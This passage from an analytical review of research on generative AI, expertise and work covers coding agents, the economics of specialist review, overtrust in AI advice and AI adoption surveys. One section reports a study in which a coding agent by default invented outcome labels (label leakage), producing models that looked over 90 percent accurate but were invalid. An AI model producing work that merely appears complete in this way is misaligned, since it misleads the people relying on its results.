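A later experiment found that people kept a little more of their gains once they no longer had AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in late 2025, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Participants had to read several sources, work out what was going wrong and write a reply to their boss. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between people with more and less education, from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. The less educated gained 1.24 standard deviations while they had AI. On questions answered without it immediately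 afterward, they were still 0.17 ahead of similar people who hadn't used it. The task required no specialist knowledge, so the result concerns general education and doesn't show whether AI can make up for training in a particular field.

### A newer agent and a misleading result

Among studies that use a 2026 model, the closest to a repeat of BCG's experiment is the much smaller *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists work for half an hour with an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task, taken from a software company's hiring process for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. Participants were told in the instructions that the data contained no record of who had left.

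An agent asked to predict which employees will quit can easily go wrong without anyone noticing. For example, it might label anyone with long hours and few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict who left from hours and meetings. The model would be right more than 90 percent of the time because it reproduces the agent's rule, but it would not show why people quit. Data scientists call this label leakage, and in the researchers' trials the agent did it by default when given only the task.

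Of the 20 participants, 15 presented a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. People who delegated more to the agent finished more of the task but were also more likely to produce an invalid solution. Those who knew data science were more likely to split the task into parts and question the agent's output, and they tended to finish less. A manager who judged the work by how complete it looked would often have preferred the worse work.

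Ma and colleagues present these results as hypotheses for larger studies. They chose a task that would produce this failure, so 11 in 15 isn't an error rate for data science in general. They also allowed half an hour for an assignment that job applicants had days to complete. More time might have let the data scientists finish, but it's less clear that it would have helped people who didn't see the problem.

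### Other occupations using a coding agent

The largest body of evidence comes from software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. They were using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic had a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) read the transcripts and infer three things about each session:

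- Expertise in the task at hand, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model looked at how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether the person tended to correct Claude or the other way round. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.
- Occupation, based on clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. Writing code didn't count as evidence of being a programmer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70 percent of sessions.
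- Success, meaning that the person achieved what they set out to do. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as software passing its tests, a saved change to the code that matched the request, or the user saying that it worked.

In sessions that changed any code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. The rates of at least partial success were 89 and 88 percent. The ten largest occupation groups all had verified success rates within seven percentage points of the software group's, and managers had a slightly higher rate than the software group.

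Expertise in the task made a bigger difference. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people rated intermediate or higher. Novices reached at least partial success in 77 percent of sessions, compared with 91 to 92 percent for the others. When a session ran into trouble, 4 percent of novices still reached verified success, compared with 15 percent of experts. Novices gave up on 19 percent of troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the subject was almost as useful as mastery.

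On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

More expert users got more work out of each instruction. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. But experts also did different work. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added only 9 percent more actions and 13 percent more output. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output.

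### How far the software results can be trusted

The expertise and success ratings come from the same transcripts, and the same action can raise both. Someone who tells Claude to write tests looks more expert, and the tests then provide the evidence for verified success. A novice whose program works just as well may leave no such evidence, so the ratings probably exaggerate the gap in verified success. This affects partial success less, and there the gap between novices and the rest is smaller but still clear.

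The comparison between occupations has a different weakness because people choose their own tasks. A lawyer's short script and an engineer's change to a payment system each count as one success, so *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* doesn't show that a lawyer could do the engineer's work. Lawyers who use Claude Code are also probably more technical than most lawyers. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, didn't observe whether anyone later used the code, or whether it was secure and easy to maintain.

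*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) argued that non-professionals would struggle to build complex software just by describing what they want. Anthropic's results don't refute this, because they don't show how complex the non-programmers' projects were. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software this way. Non-coders, novices and professional developers had similar opinions of the code's quality but checked it differently, which is another reason for caution.

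The study is better evidence for some kinds of task crossover than for others. Suppose a lawyer who isn't a programmer has Claude write a script that flags missing clauses in contracts. Claude can write the code to search the files, and the lawyer knows which clauses ought to be there, which determines whether the script is useful. A marketer who reviews contracts doesn't have that legal knowledge. In Anthropic's terms, the lawyer could count as an expert, and the marketer would probably be a novice.

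### Knowing the subject and testing the result

Distance from one's own field explains some of these results, but job titles are a poor measure of it. Anthropic's accountant can direct a coding agent well, while IG's developers couldn't turn an AI draft into a good marketing article, even though accounting seems about as far from programming as programming is from marketing. The accountant lacks only the technique, which the agent supplies. IG's developers had a tool that could write, but they didn't know what a marketing article should do.

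*Verified, not generated* (2026) finds a similar pattern in other research. AI tended to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers when its output was reliably good or supplied expertise that the weaker workers lacked. It tended to widen the gap or do harm when users had to decide which output to accept. In one study of the second kind, which Cruces and colleagues also describe, small-business owners in Kenya got advice from an AI assistant. The stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost, with no significant effect on average.

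Being able to test the result can make up for some missing knowledge. Even a novice knows something is wrong when a script crashes, but there is no such signal when someone cuts the best line from an article. A test also helps only if a wrong answer would fail it. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the model's accuracy score looked like a test, but flawed models scored very well, and it took some knowledge of data science to see that the score was meaningless. Even a good test takes time to run, which is one argument for keeping specialists.

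*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that people's skill at getting useful output from AI, filtering it and verifying it predicted how much they gained, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. If this holds widely, some training in using AI might help non-specialists more than studying the field would. IG's experience suggests the opposite, because Candelon and Bojinov describe the technical staff there as highly capable with AI tools. The two findings may be compatible, since verifying an answer depends partly on general habit and partly on knowing the subject, and tasks differ in how much of each they need.

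This evidence suggests that the marketer with the ten contracts would have trouble catching mistakes. A contract gives no error message, so a bad clause may go unnoticed until there's a dispute. The company's lawyer could help by writing a list of acceptable clauses and telling the marketer to refer anything that departs from it back to the lawyer. The marketer could then check each contract against the list, though the check would still depend on the lawyer's knowledge.

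Better models could change this without the marketer learning anything. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as AI improves. If people who don't know a subject perform at the model's baseline, as Bojinov says, their work will get better whenever the model does. But if the AI's unedited contract reviews became as good as a lawyer's, the company might no longer need the marketer to review contracts either.

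## Why would specialists still be needed?

The main argument for specialists is that companies will still need them to check what AI produces. AI makes plausible drafts easy to produce, so people produce more of them, including in fields they don't know. The person who asked for a draft often can't see what is wrong with it, so someone else, usually a specialist, has to find the errors and answer for the result.

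*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a paper on how software engineering students rely on AI, describes a student who gave the AI the most control over the parts of a project they knew least about. The AI then changed "a ton of things at once", and the student couldn't tell whether it was on the right track. The student could see that the feature never worked, but errors in a contract are much easier to miss.

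### When a review pays

Suppose a marketer needs a supplier contract. An AI-assisted draft costs $20 and has a 10 percent chance of containing an error that costs the company $2,000. A lawyer can review the draft for $100 and catch 90 percent of errors. The lawyer could instead write the contract without AI for $300, with a 2 percent chance of the same error.

| Approach | Cost of the work | Chance of an error | Expected cost of errors | Total |
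| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI draft, no review | $20 | 10% | $200 | $220 |
| AI draft, reviewed by lawyer | $120 | 1% | $20 | $140 |
| Lawyer alone | $300 | 2% | $40 | $340 |

The review costs $100 and prevents $180 of expected losses, so it is worth buying. But if AI improved until only 5 percent of drafts had an error, the review would prevent just $90 of losses, and the company would do better to skip it. In general, a review pays as long as

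$$p > \frac{R}{cL}$$

where $p$ is the draft's error rate, $R$ is the price of the review, $c$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches and $L$ is the cost of an error.

With these numbers the break-even error rate is about 5.6 percent, but it depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs $20,000, the review is worth paying for until the error rate falls below about 0.6 percent, whereas at $500 it is worth paying for only above 22 percent. A company might therefore keep paying lawyers to read its largest deals long after it stops paying them to read routine contracts.

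Even if the company still needs the lawyer, it may need less of the lawyer's time. If the fees reflect hours worked, a review takes a third as long as writing the contract. But reviews can be slow. If checking the draft took as long as writing the contract and cost $300, the reviewed draft would cost $340 in total, the same as using the lawyer alone, and the unreviewed draft would be the cheapest option.

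Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this kind of calculation. They argue that as AI makes it cheap to do work, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where $w$ is the checker's wage, $t$ is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, and $S$ is the checker's experience. Corporate strategy is expensive to check because its results may take years to appear. A company that pays an expert to approve a strategy is mostly paying for someone to take responsibility for the outcome.

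The theory also explains why companies may check too little. Suppose half the cost of a bad contract falls on someone other than the company. The company treats a $2,000 error as a $1,000 one, and a review saves it money only if the error rate is above 11 percent. At 10 percent it would skip the review, even though the review would prevent more harm than it costs. Catalini and colleagues conclude that stricter liability would create demand for expert checking. They offer no data, so their paper can't show how large this effect would be.

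### The burden of checking code

Checking is easiest to observe in open-source software, because much of it happens in public. Anyone can propose a change to a project's code (a pull request), and the maintainers decide whether to accept it.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of the first version of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, which came out in 2021. They compared Microsoft-owned projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages it didn't. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5 percent more commits (saved changes to the code). The most active quarter made 19 percent fewer commits and reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests (proposed changes). Pull requests also needed 2.4 percent more rework after submission.

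The argument for specialists predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The change was about ten more reviews and 164 fewer commits a year per experienced contributor. Ten reviews can hardly have taken as long as 164 commits, so something else probably contributed to the drop in commits. In the main comparison of experienced contributors with everyone else, the increase in reviewing was significant only at the 10 percent level. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) reports that experienced developers' code contributions rose by 6.1 percent with Copilot, though coordination time rose by 6.7 percent.

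The data on Microsoft's projects end in July 2022, before ChatGPT came out. By June 2026, AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The paper also cites Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing developers' work. Faros compared periods of low and high AI use at the same organizations, covering 22,000 developers. Pull requests' median time in review rose by 441.5 percent, and merges without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Time in review probably includes waiting, so reviewers may not have spent much longer on each change. The increase in unreviewed merges suggests that some companies check less when there are more drafts to review.

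More drafts create more work for experts only if someone wants the drafts, and projects can also refuse them. In January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws because AI-generated reports were taking up its maintainers' attention and few were useful. GitHub now lets projects limit pull requests from outsiders or turn pull requests off.

Experts can save time by choosing what to check. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests from AI agents. Maintainers accepted 28.3 percent of them almost immediately, but agents often abandoned a change when a reviewer gave subjective feedback. A simple model could predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review, using clues such as the size of the change and the types of file. Flagging 20 percent of all the pull requests found 69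 percent of the difficult ones.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

Outside software, most of the evidence on checking comes from surveys about "workslop", which is AI-generated work that looks good but doesn't help get the task done. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees (Fortune, 2025). Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they spent nearly two hours dealing with each instance.

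The two hours overstate the time lost to AI, because colleagues' work takes time to deal with anyway. A BetterUp researcher told AB magazine for *Stop the workslop* that the recipient would have spent only about 20 minutes less if the sender hadn't used AI. BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 per employee a month. If that estimate is based on the full two hours, the extra cost due to AI is closer to $31.

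The survey is also only indirect evidence about specialists, because just under half of the workslop came from colleagues at the same level, and the person who cleaned it up may have had no more training than the sender. In a larger survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, 55 percent had passed off AI-generated material as their own, according to the University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*. This finding matters more for specialists, because a lawyer who thinks a careful colleague wrote a contract may not look for the kinds of mistakes AI makes.

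### People who trust AI too much

The marketer also has to know when to ask the lawyer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it.

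In a later experiment, people with AI got 10 percent of the questions right, while people without it got 28 percent right. Yet average confidence was 76 with AI and 30 without it. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made those with AI consult it a little less and raised their accuracy to 17 percent. People without AI got 33 percent right under the same payment scheme.

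These numbers don't show how often AI misleads people, because the researchers wanted it to be wrong, and newer models could answer most of the questions they tried. Film trivia is also far from office work. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments on 1,372 people in which Shaw and Nave found a similar effect with reasoning problems. Faulty AI advice made people less accurate, and consulting the AI made them more confident even when it led them to a wrong answer. If the marketer reacts the same way, they may not send the lawyer a contract that the lawyer ought to see.

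Specialists also trust AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and nearly a third of the later ones wrong, so radiologists using a real product might do better or worse.

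In the contract example, if the lawyer caught only 45.5 percent of errors, the reviewed draft would cost about $229 in total, compared with $220 for the unreviewed one. The argument for specialists therefore depends on their being good at reviewing AI's work, and being good at writing contracts doesn't guarantee that.

A company can organize the review to reduce this problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the AI's two best answers helped people when the AI was right but didn't significantly help when it was wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the AI's answers, didn't show this pattern, but they scored about 8 percentage points below the baseline on questions the AI got right. A lawyer could likewise list the clauses a contract needs before reading the draft, which makes the review more independent but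 also slower and more expensive.

### Shipper's argument that experts will have more work

Dan Shipper goes further and argues in Every's *After Automation* (2026) that AI will increase the demand for experts. He runs Every, a company of about 30 people that publishes writing about AI and makes software. In his account, AI learns from work that people have already done, so it makes existing skills easy to obtain. Everyone starts using it, including for work outside their own field, and the results all look alike. Buyers get tired of this and want work that fits their own situation. Shipper thinks that only people can provide it, because they know what a particular customer or piece of software needs now.

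Every's staff often work outside their fields. In a podcast interview with Shipper, published as *Transcript*, chief operating officer Brandon Gell recalled sending an engineer code changes without knowing whether they worked. The engineer liked the idea and redid the code. Every's experts also write rules and build automatic checks to improve other people's drafts before the experts see them. Some take on projects that used to be too big for them.

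Most of Shipper's evidence about jobs comes from one company, Every, which grew from about 15 people to 30 in a year while automating everything it could, according to Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*. But Shipper told Platformer that Every could hire partly because the business was growing, and that one engineer can now run an entire software product, which wasn't possible before. A company like that can need fewer people per product and still hire because it has more products. Every also sells writing and training about AI, so it benefits from the AI boom in a way most employers don't.

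Gell asked whether the argument would hold at a mature company with thousands of employees, and mentioned that the software company ClickUp had just laid off about a fifth of its staff. Shipper replied that layoffs often have other causes, such as poor results or a change of strategy. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a company with steady demand would need more experts.

As with the ten contracts, demand would have to grow to make up for the work that AI takes over. In one week in May 2026, Every's AI customer support agent closed 81 of 202 conversations without a human, so the number of conversations would have to be about two-thirds higher to keep the human staff as busy as before. Shipper limits his claim to expert knowledge work, so customer support isn't a counterexample to it.

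The argument also depends on buyers noticing the difference and paying for it. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) cites research in which people paid more for work they thought had taken human effort, even when it looked identical to a machine's. But they were paying for human effort, which a beginner can supply as well as an expert. Sameness is also fine for many purchases. For example, a company is probably happy for its routine supplier contract to look like everyone else's.

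Shipper expects AI to keep improving, and guesses that within a year it will do about as well as senior engineers on Every's own test of rewriting a badly built program. He argues that somebody still has to decide whether to rewrite the program at all, and that when AI learns to make that decision, people will move on to a larger one. People will probably go on setting the goals for a good while, but it's unclear how many people that takes or whether they have to be specialists. For example, a founder could decide what to build and employ one engineer instead of five.

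### Can AI do the checking?

The strongest reply to the argument for specialists is that AI can increasingly check its own work. It doesn't have to check as well as a specialist. Suppose an AI checker costs $5 per contract and catches half the errors. The error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent, just below the break-even point for hiring the lawyer. The contract now costs $125 in total without the lawyer and $135 with the lawyer.

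The company Every has already automated some expert checking. Shipper used 30,000 past edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee, to build a copy-editing agent. Staff now ask the agent for an edit in her style, and it learns from her corrections. Shipper says the agent isn't perfect but frees Lee for more interesting work. Catalini and colleagues see such checking as a trap for experts, because it produces the data that others need to automate it.

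They also warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the draft. Suppose the checker catches half the errors in a trial but only one in ten in real contracts. The company skips the lawyer because it believes 5 percent of its contracts still have errors, but 9 percent do. Each contract then costs $205 instead of the $143 it would have cost with the lawyer. This problem is serious for contracts but matters much less for something like a mathematical proof, which people can check without knowing how the AI found it.

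In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's AI code reviewer in 2025 or early 2026 with maintainers who hadn't. Those with the AI reviewer then reviewed about 10 percent more pull requests. Human contributors submitted more for about a month and then fewer than in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. At any given moment, a human's pull request was about 4 percent more likely to be accepted if the AI had reviewed it, and a bot's was about 21 percent less likely.

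So the AI reviewer sped up some checking without reducing the number of changes maintainers had to look at. But maintainers chose whether to use it, and some may have used it because they expected more work. Most of the bots followed fixed rules and weren't AI agents. A person still made the final decision on every change, so the results don't show what would happen if a project let the AI decide.

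Some buyers will also accept lower quality. A small business that can't afford $300 for a lawyer may be glad to get a $20 contract with some risk in it. That contract doesn't replace a specialist, because the business would never have hired one. Other buyers want checked work but can't tell whether anyone has checked it. Catalini and colleagues argue that sellers who skip the checking can then undercut those who pay for it, so specialists lose work even where their reviews are worth the money.

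Guarantees could solve that problem, and Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to compete by offering them. A company might buy contract reviews from an AI firm that promises to pay for any mistakes. The AI firm would need lawyers to limit its losses, but they could check a sample of contracts from thousands of customers. Each customer would then need less of its own lawyer's time.

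## Which tasks has AI taken over within jobs?

AI now helps with a wide range of tasks, but there is little sign that it has completely taken over many of them. Researchers mainly check this by surveying workers, studying logs of what people do with AI, or looking at the tasks employers list in job advertisements. Surveys can include people who don't use AI, but they rely on memory and cover only what the researchers thought to ask. Logs record what people actually did, but usually on one company's product, and they don't show what happened afterward. Advertisements show tasks entering and leaving jobs, but only as employers describe them to applicants.

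### What workers report

The most detailed survey, by Bick and colleagues, covers nearly 14,000 US workers aged 18 to 64 in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. O\*NET lists about 2,000 detailed work activities, too many to ask each worker about. So each respondent named their occupation, saw the ten activities that O\*NET rates as most important for it, and ticked the ones they did (4.7 on average). Those who used generative AI at work then ticked the activities it regularly helped them with.

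An occupation's adoption rate is the share of its workers who use AI for any part of their job. A task's adoption rate is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it.

By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used AI for their jobs, up from 33 percent in August 2024. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five used it. But adoption was above 50 percent in only about 40 percent of occupations and fewer than 3 percent of tasks. Bick and colleagues call this "widespread but shallow". The tasks with the highest rates were reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, at 61 percent each. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, such as computer research, people use it for different parts of the job.

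The task explains only about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Accounting for differences between individual workers raises the share explained to 44 percent, and age, sex, race and education account for little of the increase. Some people use AI for much more of their work than others who do the same tasks.

Experience may be one reason. Among AI users in similar jobs, those who had already used it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than those who hadn't. They may have been keener to begin with, so Bick and colleagues also tried to predict each person's AI use from how often other people used AI for the same tasks. When the mix of other tasks in someone's job raised their AI use on those tasks by 10 percentage points, they were 5 to 7 points more likely to use it for the task in question. This estimate assumes that keen users don't choose the more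 AI-friendly tasks within their broad occupation, but some probably do. If using AI for one task does lead people to use it for others, workers should use it for more tasks even if models don't improve.

The question about what AI "helps" with doesn't distinguish between AI helping a little and AI doing the whole task. Epoch AI's survey made that distinction and found that it was still uncommon for AI to do most or all of a task.

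A bigger problem for testing the substitution claim is that a task's adoption rate covers only people who still do the task. If software takes over all of a company's billing questions, the customer service staff stop reporting that task and are no longer counted in the rate, so complete automation could go undetected.

The mix of tasks that people reported barely changed. Tasks' shares of all reported work in November 2025 correlated at about 0.98 with their shares in each of the other survey rounds. Bick and colleagues present this as a sign that their survey is consistent. It is also some evidence that AI didn't eliminate many common tasks over those nine months, though the correlation would stay high even if AI had taken over a tenth of the work in several of them.

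### Predicted and actual use

Exposure scores predict AI adoption moderately well for whole occupations. The best score that Bick and colleagues tested explains 53 percent of the variation between occupations, though some older or more cautious scores explain almost none. For tasks, the best score explains 44 percent of the variation. The scores poorly predict whether a particular worker uses AI, because even a worker's exact occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses it.

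Some of the largest misses are informative. These predictions come from a score based on what AI could do with good supporting software:

| Occupation or task | Predicted adoption | Actual adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% |
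| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Prescribing medical treatments or devices | 25.5% | 4.9% |
| Researching laws, precedents or other legal data | 27.8% | 50.1% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, liability and fixed procedures limit the use of AI in clerical and medical work, and that workers with more freedom find uses nobody predicted. Half of those who research the law use AI for it, compared with one in thirteen of those who check documents. The low figure for checking documents fits the argument that people still do the verification. But the two groups are mostly different people in different jobs, so the contrast doesn't show that lawyers research with AI and then check by hand.

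The extreme cases may also be unreliable, because Bick and colleagues included any occupation or task with at least 20 observations. With only 20 people, a true adoption rate of 50 percent could easily show up as 30 or 70 percent, and such chance results are more likely to end up on a list of the largest misses. The figure for construction equipment operators may be one of them. Similarly, nobody in the survey reported using AI to record service or repair work, but if that sample was only 20 people, the true rate could still be more than 10 percent.

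### Why chat logs give a different picture

Logs count conversations, which is not the same as counting the people who use AI for a task. In the framework that Bick and colleagues use, the number of chats about task $t$ is proportional to

$$\omega_t \, a_t \, n_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is how common the task is, $a_t$ is the share of people doing it who use AI, and $n_t$ is how many chats each use takes.

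Suppose 100 people write research reports and half of them use AI to do it, while 500 people answer customer questions and a tenth of them use AI. Each task then has 50 AI users. If each user has one chat, the two tasks look equally important in the log, even though their adoption rates are 50 and 10 percent. Tasks that take a lot of back and forth also get extra weight, as they do in OpenAI's message counts.

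Chats are also hard to match to tasks. When an economics professor asks for help analyzing data, O\*NET would count this as "research topics in area of expertise". A classifier that sees only the text would probably choose "analyze data to identify trends", which O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Bick and colleagues think this is why so many chats are assigned to a few generic activities. In OpenAI's data, 15.1 percent of chats are classified as editing written materials, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. In the survey, editing makes up 0.1 percent of AI-assisted work.

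The ten largest activities make up 46 to 61 percent of use in data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, compared with 22 percent in the survey. Most of the disagreement between the survey and each company's log comes from a few activities. In each comparison, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference.

This is a good argument against using chat logs to work out which occupations use AI most, as several studies of employment have done, but a weaker one against using them as a record of what AI does. The professor really was analyzing data, which the survey's label would hide. The survey also covers only the ten main tasks in each occupation, so it misses the odd jobs that people may be especially likely to give to a chatbot. The companies' logs differ from each other about as much as they differ from the survey, so differences between their users probably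 matter too.

### Handing a whole task to Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. It sorts conversations into five types and groups these into two categories:

- Automation includes directive conversations, in which someone hands over a task ("translate this document"), and feedback loops, in which they also ask for changes ("make it more casual").
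- Augmentation includes task iteration, in which the person and Claude develop the work together, validation, in which Claude checks the person's work, and learning.

Feedback loops are hard to distinguish from task iteration. Someone who asks for five rounds of changes to an email is steering the work quite closely, but could still count as automating it.

According to Anthropic, automation accounted for about half of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat website, in 2025, and 77 percent of business use through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026) found a small shift toward augmentation on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, and a sharp fall in automation in the API data.

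These shifts could have happened even if people were delegating as much as before. Coding was moving from the website to Claude Code, whose traffic appears in the API data. Suppose 50 of 100 website conversations are automated, and 20 of those 50 move to Claude Code. The website's automated share falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, although people are delegating the same work. Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, each with its own label, which makes the API shares hard to compare over time. *Learning curves* found that users on Claude.ai were giving Claude slightly more autonomy in February, even as the augmentation share rose.

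For the latest report in the series, published in June, Anthropic (2026) had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Most of the difference was not due to Claude Code users choosing stronger models. So the product seems to matter a good deal, and people may delegate more as they move from chatbots to agents even if the models stay the same.

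But handing a whole task to AI doesn't necessarily replace a worker. In February 2026, 42 percent of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12 percent were for coursework, so fewer than half were for work. Someone who has Claude translate a supplier's email might otherwise have guessed at its meaning rather than hired a translator. And an office manager who used to spend an hour a week translating emails still has the rest of the job to do.

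Anthropic also linked usage data to survey responses from about 9,700 Claude users. People who used Claude in more automated ways thought AI could do more of their work, but they were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job prospects. Enthusiasm for AI may explain both the delegation and the optimism, though the result held up when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had been using Claude. The survey measured expectations rather than outcomes, and about 30 percent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

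### The user's task and the AI's task

A conversation that counts as augmentation can also replace someone. If Claude teaches a shopkeeper how to fill in a tax form, Anthropic would classify that as learning, but the shopkeeper may no longer pay an accountant. In Anthropic's survey, 27 percent of respondents said AI saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy.

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, uses a method better suited to such cases. The researchers took 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 and classified each one twice, once by what the user was trying to do and once by what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train someone to use it. In 40 percent of conversations,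 the two sets of work activities didn't overlap at all.

The distinction helps to show whose work is at stake. Someone who gets an AI's help with printing still does the printing, but the colleague who used to explain the printer might have lost work. Anthropic's categories describe how the user and Claude share the work, whereas Microsoft's also identify work that a third person might have done. The lawyer with the ten contracts is in a similar position to that third person, losing work because a marketer talked to an AI.

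Tomlinson and colleagues then score each occupation $i$ by how applicable AI is to its work:

$$a_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[f_j \ge 0.0005]\,c_j\,s_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is activity $j$'s share of the occupation's work, $c_j$ is how often Copilot completed the task, and $s_j$ is how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The middle term is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a job is half writing and half repairing machines. Copilot completes 90 percent of the writing tasks and can handle at least a moderate part of the writing half the time. Repairs make up less than 0.05 percent of Copilot use, so they add nothing to the score, which is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$.

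They calculate this separately for user goals and AI actions, but their main score is the average of the two, which blurs the distinction that makes the study useful. An occupation whose members get a lot of help from AI can end up with the same score as one whose services people now get from AI instead.

Tomlinson and colleagues also show that the share of workers with a given amount of AI-affected work depends heavily on the threshold for counting an activity. The same caution applies to Anthropic's estimate that 49 percent of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude. That estimate is cumulative, so once a task has appeared in the data often enough, it stays counted.

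The Copilot conversations are from 2024 and mostly involve a free chatbot answering questions, so they provide little evidence about agents. Tomlinson and colleagues also didn't know the users' occupations or what employers did next.

### Tasks that disappear from job advertisements

Unlike adoption rates, job postings can show a task dropping out of a job. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) analyzed a sample of 9.4 million US online job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and judge whether current AI tools could substantially cut the time each task takes without lowering its quality. Each posting gets its own exposure score, so scores can differ within the same occupation.

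Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs (reallocation) or because they list fewer exposed tasks within the same kind of job (redesign). Wang and colleagues separate the two by grouping postings by occupation, industry and seniority. If group $c$ starts with a share $s_c$ of postings and average exposure $e_c$, the total change is

$$\Delta E = \sum_c \Delta s_c\, e_c + \sum_c s_c\, \Delta e_c + \sum_c \Delta s_c\, \Delta e_c$$

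The first sum is reallocation, the second is redesign, and the third is an interaction that arises when both change in the same group.

Suppose half of all postings are for analysts, with an exposure of 60 percent, and half are for warehouse supervisors, with an exposure of 20 percent. The average is 40 percent. Later, analysts make up 40 percent of postings and their exposure has dropped to 50 percent, while supervisors' exposure is unchanged, so the average is 32 percent. Reallocation lowers the average by 4 points and redesign lowers it by 5, while the interaction between them raises it by 1.

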